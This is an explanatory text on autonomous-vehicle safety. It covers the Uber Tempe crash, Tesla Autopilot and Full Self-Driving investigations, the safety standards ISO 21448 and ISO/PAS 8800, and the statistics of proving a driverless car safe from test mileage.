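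Classification can reduce these false alarms if the car uses it to relax a cautious default. The car would begin to slow for anything on a converging path, and carry on only if it had good evidence that the object was harmless or would stop. Uber's software instead treated any object it could not identify as stationary. With a cautious default, a classification error like the one in Tempe would more often delay the passengers by a few seconds than kill a pedestrian. The car could still make a fatal mistake if it misclassified an object with high confidence.

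The results for Volvo's emergency braking show that earlier and harder braking could have prevented the crash. They do not show that a car following this rule can brake sensibly without identifying what is in front of it, because Volvo's system recognises pedestrians and cyclists.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018. Its new software can predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk, and it keeps an object's previous positions when it reclassifies the object. The first change adds a context to the specification, while the second also helps with objects the specification doesn't list.

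Uber also removed the one-second pause and allowed the car to brake even if braking could only make a collision less severe. It raised the jerk limit, which caps how quickly deceleration can change, from 5 to 20 m/s³. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It put a second operator back in each car, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator behind the wheel looks away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department.

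Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software and reported that the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking in time to avoid her. But Uber ran the test itself, six months after the crash, when its engineers knew exactly what to prepare for. Because the new software recognised her as a pedestrian, the test did not show whether keeping a record of her previous positions would have been enough if it had misclassified her again.

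The new tests took place on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause, but this is weak evidence of how the software would behave on faster roads.

### What the Board recommended

The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, to require a safety report from every company testing automated driving on public roads, and to evaluate whether each company's safeguards were adequate. These reports had been voluntary until then, and only 16 companies had submitted one, although California alone had issued testing permits to 62.

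The National Transportation Safety Board asked Arizona to require an application, reviewed by experts, before developers test automated vehicles on public roads. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It also asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system, which the company expected to take until 2024. The recommendations concern the supervision of testing, and none would require a developer to change how its software treats an object it cannot classify.

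## Tesla driver assistance on roads it was not designed for

Uber had approved the road its test car was on in Tempe, but some Tesla drivers have died while using the company's driver assistance on roads that Tesla ruled out in its manual and did not block in its software. Autopilot, Tesla's basic system, combines cruise control that keeps the car's distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it all the time.

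### The manual and the software

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown's Model S was travelling at 74 mph on US-27A, a four-lane highway near Williston, Florida, when it hit a lorry turning left across the road. The car passed under the trailer and Brown died. Autopilot was on but never detected the lorry, because Tesla had not designed it to recognise crossing traffic.

Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads". The next page was stricter and mentioned only roads that vehicles enter and leave by ramps. US-27A is a highway, so a driver who read only the first warning might have thought it qualified, but side roads cross it at the same level, so it did not fit the stricter description.

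NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes soft constraints like these, which Tesla stated but did not enforce, from hard constraints, which the software enforced. For example, drivers had to wear a seat belt, and Autosteer needed visible lane markings. The software also used a map to classify roads, but by a different criterion from the manual's. It classified State Road 24, where Brown had driven earlier, as "non-preferred" because it had no central divider, and limited the car to 5 mph above the speed limit there. On US-27A, which it classified as "preferred," it would have let him drive at 90 mph.

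Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of Brown's 41-minute trip, and it detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total. It displayed seven warnings, but he could reset the sequence each time by touching the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked Tesla and five other car makers to limit driver assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to find a way to verify that the car makers had done so. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Tesla's system had "worked as designed" but was designed for "a limited range of environments", according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017).

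Nearly three years later, a Model 3 hit a lorry that was crossing US 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, and the car's driver also died. By then the manual specified that Autopilot was for roads with no cross traffic, but 34 roads and driveways joined the highway in the five miles around the crash site. The software still allowed Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

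The Delray Beach driver had switched Autosteer on 9.9 seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At 69 mph, it would have warned him only after about 25 seconds, or some 770 m. In both crashes the lorry driver had failed to give way, and the Board concluded that an attentive car driver could have reacted in time.

### Tesla's reply

The other five manufacturers answered the recommendation to the Board's satisfaction. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to verify such limits and would act if it found a defect. Tesla sent no formal answer. During the investigation of another fatal crash, in Mountain View, California, it argued that an operational design domain doesn't limit a Level 2 system, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". On this view, attentive drivers can use Autopilot safely on both divided and undivided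 roads.

The argument has some force, because ordinary cruise control also works on streets where using it would be foolish, and manufacturers leave that decision to the driver. But Tesla's reply is hard to reconcile with its own manual, and the NTSB argues that Level 2 systems need enforced limits even more than higher-level systems do, because they can handle less.

Tesla's reply also changes the specified context of use from a kind of road to a kind of user, one who keeps watching. The safety of Autopilot on US 441 then depends on how many drivers keep watching. Uber's trained operator in Tempe did not, and the Board cites research showing that ordinary drivers often don't fully understand what such systems can do.

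### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. It opened another in August 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the roadside, and this time it examined drivers' behaviour as well as the technology.

The investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. For the 446 crashes from 2018 to August 2022, they studied camera video, event recorder data and computer logs from the cars. For the 510 from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions, though they had video and logs for some. They also drove Teslas and competing cars. The table gives the results from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

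| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta, Tesla's more capable system | 75 | 1 |
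| Other | 37 | 0 |

For 109 of the frontal collisions, the investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 cases and at least ten in 19. Where they had data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers had not braked at all or had braked less than a second before impact.

A hand on the wheel can satisfy Autopilot's attention checks, but it is poor evidence that the driver is looking at the road. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes an earlier group of 11 crashes in which drivers satisfied these checks and had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last few seconds. Four of the cars had issued no attention warning.

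NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that the system combined weak checks on drivers with extensive control of the car, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Autosteer resisted drivers' steering adjustments and switched off, which could discourage them from helping to steer, whereas other makers' systems allowed adjustments and then resumed by themselves. The agency also objected to the name Autopilot because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

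The crash counts can't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it, because nobody knows the true crash rate. Tesla rarely learns of a crash automatically unless an airbag or similar device has deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. NHTSA also doesn't break down the frontal collisions by road type, although the crashes in which cars lost grip included some where Autopilot was in use in conditions that Tesla advised against. One of the fatal crashes was much like those in Williston and Delray Beach. In Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway.

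### The recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its US cars with Autopilot, conceding that Autopilot's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla issued a software update that still let drivers use Autosteer on roads other than those the manual specifies. According to Teslarati, the update added checks on drivers who used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways or near traffic controls, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

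Four months later the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and Tesla's statement that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when the agency tested cars with the cabin camera covered, warnings started no earlier than before the update. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 98.8% of the cars (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026). That completion rate is high, but it doesn't measure whether drivers became more attentive.

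### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility and at junctions

Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is also a Level 2 system, but it follows a route, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights. It is therefore meant to handle junctions that are outside Autosteer's stated context. Visibility is harder for Tesla to specify in advance because it can change during a trip.

In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating four Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, nine incidents, with six more under review.

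Full Self-Driving relies on cameras, so Tesla added software to detect when they can't see well and alert the driver. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's finding that in the crashes it had reviewed, this software failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In those crashes, the Tesla had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the software, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

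In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a further request for information. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage, says the request's subjects include an internal document about radar and a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. If that account is right, Tesla made the warning easier to miss while the driver was still the only safeguard.

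In October 2025 the agency opened a separate investigation into Teslas that had run red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. It covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). Most of these violations seem to happen at junctions. Handling junctions is part of what Tesla sells, so those at junctions are failures of completeness, whereas Brown's crash happened outside the stated context.

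Public records don't always show whether a driver used a system where it wasn't meant to be used or the system failed at a task it was meant to do. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Model 3 killed 82-year-old Stephen Field in Buena Vista, New Jersey, with "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot" on. Either the driver was using Autosteer where the manual advised against it, or Full Self-Driving failed at a task Tesla meant it to do. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the same ambiguity in partly redacted federal records of three other cases.

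Driver assistance does not always cause the crashes that happen while it is engaged. In Texas, a driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator to the floor, and the car crashed into a house and killed a woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Tesla is also taking the system to new countries, and Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium have provisionally approved it. Tesla has renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving, which addresses the kind of objection the agency raised to "Autopilot". In tests in Belgium and Denmark, cars had trouble with speed limits and road signs, and one drove onto a cycle path in Copenhagen (Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*).

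### Why uneventful trips are weak evidence

Most trips on unsuitable roads end safely, so a driver could reasonably wonder whether the manual is too cautious. Suppose a lorry pulls out dangerously in front of a commuter once in every 10,000 trips, and the commuter makes 500 trips a year. Even with a system that could never detect such a lorry, the commuter would have about a 95% chance of getting through the year without meeting one. A driver who began the year 50% sure that the system could cope should therefore be only about 51% sure after a safe year.

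People tend to become overconfident in Autopilot after using it without incident. The Delray Beach driver took US 441 to work every day, and his wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car. Investigators attributed his inattention on the morning of the crash to overreliance on the system. Such overreliance reduces safety even if the software stays the same, because an attentive driver is part of the context in which Tesla considers Autopilot safe.

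Drivers' corrections also hide some failures. If someone brakes for a crossing van before the car has to respond, the trip ends safely but nobody learns whether the software had detected the van. Ordinary traffic is a poor test too, because Autopilot is good at following a car in the same lane. At Delray Beach, its camera did not track the lorry consistently, and its camera and radar never gave matching detections of an obstacle. Following other cars for months would not have shown a driver this weakness.

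### Warning, monitoring and lock-out

A warning in a manual leaves the system available everywhere. It helps drivers who read, remember and believe it, but their experience may keep contradicting it. It also preserves less flexibility than it seems to, because being able to use the system at an unacceptable risk doesn't count as flexibility.

Monitoring the driver also keeps the system available on every road, and it would improve safety on suitable roads too. Its value depends on what the car measures and how soon it reacts. A United Nations rule that the NTSB described in 2017 called for a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel. That was much stricter than Tesla's timing, but it would not have helped at Delray Beach, where the car detected no hands on the wheel for only 7.7 seconds before the crash. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes or head could react sooner and would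 be harder to satisfy by just resting a hand on the wheel. Even an alert driver might not recover in time if the car suddenly did something dangerous.

A technical lock-out prevents drivers from switching the system on outside its stated context. The car can enforce this by road type because it can combine satellite positioning with a map, and Tesla already used such data to set speed limits for Autopilot. A lock-out based on whether a road has controlled access, rather than a central divider, would have stopped Brown from using Autosteer on US-27A. However, a lock-out removes all flexibility on the forbidden roads, even if the system could have worked on some of them.

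Manufacturers could also restrict speed instead of forbidding use. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports roughly 100 crashes involving a feature that moves Teslas around car parks, but no injuries, because the cars were moving slowly. A low speed limit on roads with cross traffic would preserve some of the benefit of driver assistance and give the driver more time to react and the car more time to brake.

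### The case against lock-out

If assistance makes attentive drivers safer, a lock-out takes that protection away from them. For example, if unassisted drivers had 10 crashes over some distance on undivided roads, attentive users of Autopilot had 8 and inattentive users had 20, a lock-out would reduce crashes overall only if users were inattentive for more than a sixth of the distance. Gaps in Tesla's crash data make it hard to replace these invented numbers with real ones. A manufacturer can reduce this loss of protection by keeping emergency braking and lane-departure warnings on when it locks out automatic steering.

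The car's information about its context can also be wrong. A map may be out of date, or satellite positioning may place the car on a motorway when it is on the road alongside. The lock-out would then refuse a suitable road or permit an unsuitable one, and some drivers might take permission as proof that the road was safe. In October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed this when Digital Trends published *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. A lock-out based on road type would have allowed Full Self-Driving there, because Interstate 80 is a motorway. If the driver's account is true, the car needed to detect the cones and flares, or that he was asleep.

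Switching off automatic steering mid-journey can also be dangerous. In the 111 crashes where drivers accidentally cancelled Autosteer, cruise control typically stayed on while nobody steered. A lock-out that ended automatic steering when the car left a motorway could cause the same confusion unless it clearly warned the driver and slowed the car if the driver did not respond.

These objections are weakest for road type, because the car can check a map before Autosteer starts. The main hazard, crossing traffic, is also well known and often fatal at speed. The objections are much stronger for visibility. To lock out Autosteer in fog, the car must detect that its cameras can't see, the ability NHTSA (2026) is investigating. Until that works, a manufacturer has to rely on more cautious driving, better sensors or a closely monitored driver.

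### The service without a driver

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service there. The same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the Cybercabs met federal safety standards, including whether it had treated some standards as inapplicable (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)).

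Tesla has to decide where and when a Cybercab may run, and can't argue that this is up to the driver. It plans to add locations gradually. In each one, the software has to follow the local rules, including those that change during the day. In October NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. Its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes, and the petitioner's evidence was three video links, so the allegation remains unproven.

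## How much evidence open roads demand

A manufacturer needs far stronger evidence for a car that drives itself than for one whose driver can correct its mistakes. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW assured its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper compares Level 3 systems with a Level 2 lane-keeping assistant. A simple limiter stops the assistant from turning the wheel violently, and the driver can correct a gentle drift. Its maker might therefore accept one failure every 1,000 hours and could check that rate in road tests. At Level 3 the driver may be looking elsewhere when the system fails, so the acceptable failure rate is much lower and much harder to check.

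### Hazards in a car that works as designed

ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. It takes the specification as given. Werling and colleagues point out that if the specification does not require the car to slow down for potholes, engineers who follow ISO 26262 will not treat hitting one at full speed as a malfunction or look for a remedy.

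ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. These can come from a *specification insufficiency*, where the specification of the required behaviour is incomplete or wrong, or a *performance insufficiency*, where the system can't reliably do what the specification requires. Either may stay harmless for years until a circumstance in the environment, called a *triggering condition*, causes it to produce dangerous behaviour.

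*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a driverless car passes a row of parked vehicles at normal speed and can't stop in time when a pedestrian steps out from between two of them. The specification insufficiency is the failure to state that hidden areas may contain pedestrians, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian in one of those areas. A better camera wouldn't help, because it couldn't see through the parked vehicles either. The developers have to add hidden areas to the car's model of the world and require the car to respond to people who might be in them, for example by slowing down.

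Performance insufficiencies are harder to remove. Werling and colleagues imagine a requirement that the car detect every pedestrian within 50 m and locate each one to within a metre. No current perception system can always do this, however long its developers work on it. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes how a detector might assign an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, although a person could hardly tell the frames apart. Engineers have to decide how many misses the car can tolerate, because they can't treat each one as a fault to find and repair, as they would under ISO 26262.

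### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them. This gives four areas, shown here with invented examples.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | A pedestrian uses a marked crossing in daylight | Someone wheels a piano across the street and the car stops |
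| Hazardous | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van | Low sun reflects off a wet tram rail and hides a cyclist |

Developers deal with a known hazardous scenario by redesigning the car or by removing the scenario from its operational design domain (ODD). They search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and road tests so that they can deal with those the same way. When they stop searching, they have to argue that the car is unlikely enough to encounter a hazardous scenario they haven't found.

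Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, object that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for this argument. Developers can foresee that glare will impair a camera, but some triggering conditions are complicated combinations of circumstances outside the car and states inside it that may be impossible to predict. Burton and McDermid conclude that some unforeseen conditions will always remain, so engineers must build systems that can cope with them. Werling and colleagues add that for Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 recommends dividing a risk limit for the whole car into targets for its parts but is vague about how to do it.

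### What a clean record proves

Developers can estimate how often the car fails, even though they can't count the hazardous scenarios they haven't found. The most direct way is to run many trials and see whether it fails at all.

If the car fails in a fraction p of trials, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

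p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A car with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of recording no failures.

The earlier test budget of 10,000 allowed 2,500 tests in each of four contexts, or about 78 in each of 128. With no failures, 2,500 tests give an upper bound of 0.12% on the failure rate, and 78 tests give 3.8%, or one failure in 27. Even 0.12% is poor for a city car. If the car passes 200 pedestrians a day and fails to detect 0.12% of them, it fails to detect one about every four days.

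The same calculation works for distance. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a car has no more than one collision per 3.85 million km. The car must then drive about 11.5 million km without a collision. A hundred test cars that each cover 300 km a day would need just over a year.

This test also fails many good cars. A car that is twice as safe as the target has a collision every 7.7 million km on average, so its chance of completing 11.5 million km without one is 22%. Even a car ten times as safe as the target fails about a quarter of the time. The manufacturer can continue after a collision, but it must then reach about 18.3 million km without a second one to support the same claim. For this reason, Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for building the whole car first and then relying only on driving to prove it safe.

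A large operator can drive such distances, and Waymo's robotaxis have driven many times as far. But an operator that collects most of its evidence after release exposes the public to the risk in the meantime.

### Updates, new cities and repeated tests

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that neither the car nor its surroundings change. Either assumption can be false without affecting the mileage total.

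Suppose the 2,500 pictures in a pedestrian test are frames from 25 short films, each showing one person. If the detector either recognises a person throughout a film or misses them throughout, the developers have only 25 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.12% to 11.3%. Similarly, driving the same few streets 50,000 times, as Uber's fleet had done in Tempe, gives developers a lot of evidence about those streets at the usual hours but much less about unusual events on them.

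A software update changes the car, so evidence from earlier versions may no longer apply. If the hundred test cars get a new version every month, each version covers only about 900,000 km. A month without a collision then supports a claim of no more than one collision per 300,000 km, which is nearly 13 times weaker than the target. The manufacturer can argue that most of the old evidence still applies because the update changed only, say, how the car parks. The argument may be right, but it depends on engineers' knowledge of how the software fits together, and the mileage can't confirm it. It is also harder to make for a retrained neural network, because retraining can alter the network's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the reason for the update.

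Moving a car to a new city can raise its collision rate even if the car itself doesn't change. Suppose the car completes its 11.5 million km without a collision in a city where 1% of driving is in snow. It has driven only 115,000 km in snow, so its collision rate there could be as high as one per 38,500 km. If the operator moves the car to a city where 20% of driving is in snow, collisions in snow alone could occur once every 192,500 km, which is 20 times the target rate.

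### Many rare and different hazards

Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the number of different hazards matters as well as their total frequency. In a hypothetical example, two cars each meet a hazardous scenario once every million km. The first car faces ten kinds of hazard, each occurring once per 10 million km, while the second faces 10,000 kinds, each occurring once per 10 billion km.

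Suppose both manufacturers drive 100 million km and fix everything they find. Each expects to meet about 100 hazards. The first manufacturer meets each of its ten kinds about ten times, so it fixes them all and has a safe car. The second meets about 100 different kinds, which leaves about 9,900 unfixed and makes its car only 1% safer.

The ISO 21448 procedure for finding unknown hazards works well when the hazards are common and hardly at all when they are rare. Open roads probably produce both, so progress is rapid while early testing finds the common hazards and slows once mainly rare ones remain. A developer who extrapolates from the first year of testing will therefore expect too much progress in the third.

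A developer can estimate which situation it is in from its own logs. The standard Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly the share of logged events whose kind has occurred only once. In the second car's log, about 99 of the 100 hazards would be the only one of their kind, so the next would almost certainly be of a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide hazards into kinds. If they file a piano, a sofa and a wardrobe together as large objects in the road, fewer hazards are the only one of their kind, and the estimate is lower.

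Grouping hazards is legitimate if one fix works for all of them. A rule to slow down for any solid object whose path converges with the vehicle's might be such a fix. General rules like this are therefore the best answer to Koopman's argument, though they help only with hazards that share a solution.

### Testing the parts separately

Werling and colleagues address the approval trap by testing the parts of a car and calculating the risk of the whole. They list the scenarios in which the car could cause harm, design a system with redundant parts, and measure how often each part fails in each scenario. They then simulate many random variations to estimate the remaining risk, and check which of their assumptions affect the estimate most.

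Their simplest example is a car with a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, which brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people. The engineers estimate each sensor's miss rate as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), so even the perfect sensor gets a rate of 1 in 1,002, and the others get 2 and 3 in 1,002. The car fails to brake when at least two sensors miss the same person. If the sensors fail independently, the probability of this is

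p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

or about 1.1 in 100,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the complete car, BMW would need about 100,000 successful stops with no failures. The calculation therefore reduces the data by a factor of about 100. (This is an average estimate. A 95% upper bound at the same level would take about 270,000 stops.)

This saving in testing depends on the camera and lidar failing independently. Suppose that spray and low sun blind both sensors together in one encounter in 10,000. The car then fails at least once in 10,000 encounters, about nine times as often as the engineers calculated. The engineers probably wouldn't notice, because a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such event. To show by testing alone that shared failures occur less than once in 100,000 encounters, they would need 300,000 encounters without one, which would eliminate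 the saving.

Engineers can reduce this problem without so much testing. Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer weaknesses, and engineers can look for the remaining ones, such as mud on the bumper, a common power supply or a mistake in a map that all the software uses. Werling and colleagues call independence the assumption of a "first analysis", and their framework includes a separate analysis of dependent performance. They warn that they chose the numbers in their examples for clarity, which made them somewhat less realistic. The example shows how much a redundant design could reduce the data needed, but it doesn't measure the reduction BMW achieved.

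### Learning from near misses

Engineers can also reduce the mileage needed by studying near misses, which are much more common than collisions. They record how close the car comes to hitting something, for example as the time left before impact. From these records, they estimate how often it would collide, using extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small measurements.

Suppose a fleet's margin falls below 1.5 seconds once every 1,000 km, below 1 second once every 20,000 km, and below half a second once every 400,000 km. Each half-second drop in the margin is 20 times rarer than the last. If the pattern continues, the margin reaches zero, and the car hits something, once every 8 million km. The fleet could make this estimate after driving 4 million km, with about ten near misses below half a second and quite possibly no collision.

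The last step is an assumption. If the final half-second made the event only ten times rarer, there would be a collision every 4 million km. The method also depends on collisions being more extreme versions of the near misses in the log. That is plausible for a car that brakes slightly late, but not for one that never detects the obstacle. Joshua Brown's Tesla did not brake at all for the lorry in Williston, and even a large number of close calls with vehicles it could detect would have revealed little about that crash.

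### Doubts about the test itself

Developers can also be wrong about how well a test represents the road. Nolte and colleagues draw on a 2023 paper by Simon Burton and B. Herd, who use the term *assurance uncertainty* for doubt about whether the evidence supports the claim. This doubt can come from chance in sampling, which is all a margin of error covers, but also from mislabelled pictures, kinds of pedestrian missing from the data, and mistakes in the argument that connects the test to the road.

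Such doubts can change the result of a test. Suppose a detector must find at least 98% of the pedestrians present, a measure called recall, and it finds 99.5% of those in the test pictures. The developers learn that about 4% of the people the car will meet belong to groups the pictures barely include, such as wheelchair users or road workers lying under a vehicle. If they assume the detector finds 80% of these people, its estimated recall on the road is 0.96 × 99.5 + 0.04 × 80, or 98.7%, which still passes. If they assume it finds only half of them, the estimate falls to 97.5%, and the detector fails.

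A larger test set of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around 99.5% but would not reduce the doubt about the missing groups. A few hundred pictures of those groups would be much more informative. The developers' figure of 80% is a guess, but leaving out the adjustment is also a guess, because it assumes that the detector finds the missing groups as easily as everyone else.

### Widening the domain in stages

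Manufacturers also reduce the evidence they need by starting with a small ODD. BMW's system began in motorway jams at low speed, where crossing traffic and pedestrians are rare. Burton and colleagues (2019) note that such restrictions make the product less useful to its owner, so manufacturers want to relax them later. Heyn's interviewees described relaxing them in small steps.

A record without collisions at each stage puts an upper bound on the harm to expect in the next. After 100,000 km without a collision, the bound is three collisions per 100,000 km. An operator that doubles its total distance at each stage would reach 11.5 million km in about seven stages, with up to three collisions expected in each. Increasing the total by a tenth each time lowers that bound to 0.3 collisions per stage but takes about 50 stages. The right choice depends on how severe the collisions would be, so an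 operator of slow delivery carts can reasonably increase its distance faster than an operator of lorries.

This calculation covers more driving under the same conditions. When the operator adds a condition, some of the earlier evidence no longer applies. If BMW raised the limit from 60 to 80 km/h, the car would need 78% more distance to brake, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Tests showing that its sensors detected stationary traffic early enough at 60 km/h would not show that they could do so at 80. Changing one condition at a time helps engineers know which results they have to repeat.

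The operator also needs to be able to revisit the decision to deploy. ISO 21448 provides for monitoring after release and for further development based on the findings. Nolte and colleagues want a new assessment and an update after any evidence that the developers underestimated a risk. In severe cases, they want the manufacturer to take the whole fleet off the road until it has solved the problem.

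### What machine learning changes

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the two older car standards to machine learning. ISO issued it in 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full standard. The specification covers AI models, which it defines as constructs that make inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Much of the safety work moves from the program code to the data. For the hidden pedestrian, Nolte and colleagues derive a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas.

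ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already analysed the whole car and given the AI component a target. Werling and colleagues object that no such target exists for Level 3 systems, because neither of the older standards explains how to derive one.

Suppose a car encounters a pedestrian in its path once every 1,000 km and hits everyone it fails to detect. To have no more than one collision per 3.85 million km, it can miss only one pedestrian in 3,850, which requires a recall of 99.97% per person. But developers often measure recall per picture, which doesn't measure whether the detector keeps missing the same person. The car takes dozens of pictures of each pedestrian. If misses in successive pictures were independent, a detector with 98% recall per picture would miss someone five times in a row only about three times in a billion, well within the limit. If a detector with the same recall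 keeps missing anyone it misses once, because of their coat or the light behind them, the car fails to detect one person in 50, far more than the limit allows.

Engineers disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from machine learning. Car makers traditionally follow the V-model, in which they set requirements for the whole car, design each part, and then test the parts and their combinations against the requirements or design for each level. This process gives engineers good reason to expect a safe system before testing starts, so tests only have to confirm it. Koopman argued in a 2024 talk that machine learning "breaks the Vee", because a trained network has no detailed design for engineers to check.

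Nolte and colleagues reply that the open context is also to blame. If programmers replaced every neural network in the car with handwritten code, they would still lack a complete list of what can happen in a street, and the specification would still omit the hidden pedestrian. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) similarly distinguish difficulties that come from the task from those that come from the technique. The latter include a trained network's sensitivity to tiny changes in its input and the difficulty of explaining its outputs.

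In the Uber crash, the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Programmers could have made that design choice without any machine learning, so it supports Nolte and colleagues' view. The unstable classification is better evidence for Koopman's. The two problems also make each other worse. A reviewer can notice a missing case by reading handwritten code, but a network still produces an answer for a case missing from its training data, and nobody can find the gap by reading the network.

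The disagreement affects how a manufacturer should spend its money. If Koopman is right about the main cause, better methods for inspecting and testing networks would restore much of the lost confidence. If Nolte and colleagues are right, the manufacturer also needs people to study streets and record their assumptions about those streets, whatever technology the car uses.

### Accepting a stated mismatch

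The methods so far try to minimize the gap between the car and its context. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) assume that some gap will remain and ask when people should accept it. They write about robots that keep learning after release, but one of their examples is a self-driving car that crashes because it wrongly predicts what a driver in a hurry will do.

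Under their proposal, developers first test the system and document what it can do, what it can't do, and what they don't know about it. In the next stage, *context alignment*, a group that includes practitioners, regulators, ethicists and people who know the place of use uses these documents to list the ways the system may not suit its context. The group judges how likely and how serious each one is, and can then accept the remaining risk, reject the deployment, or set conditions. For a robotaxi near a school, for example, the group might ask the council to ban parking so that children can't step out from behind vans.

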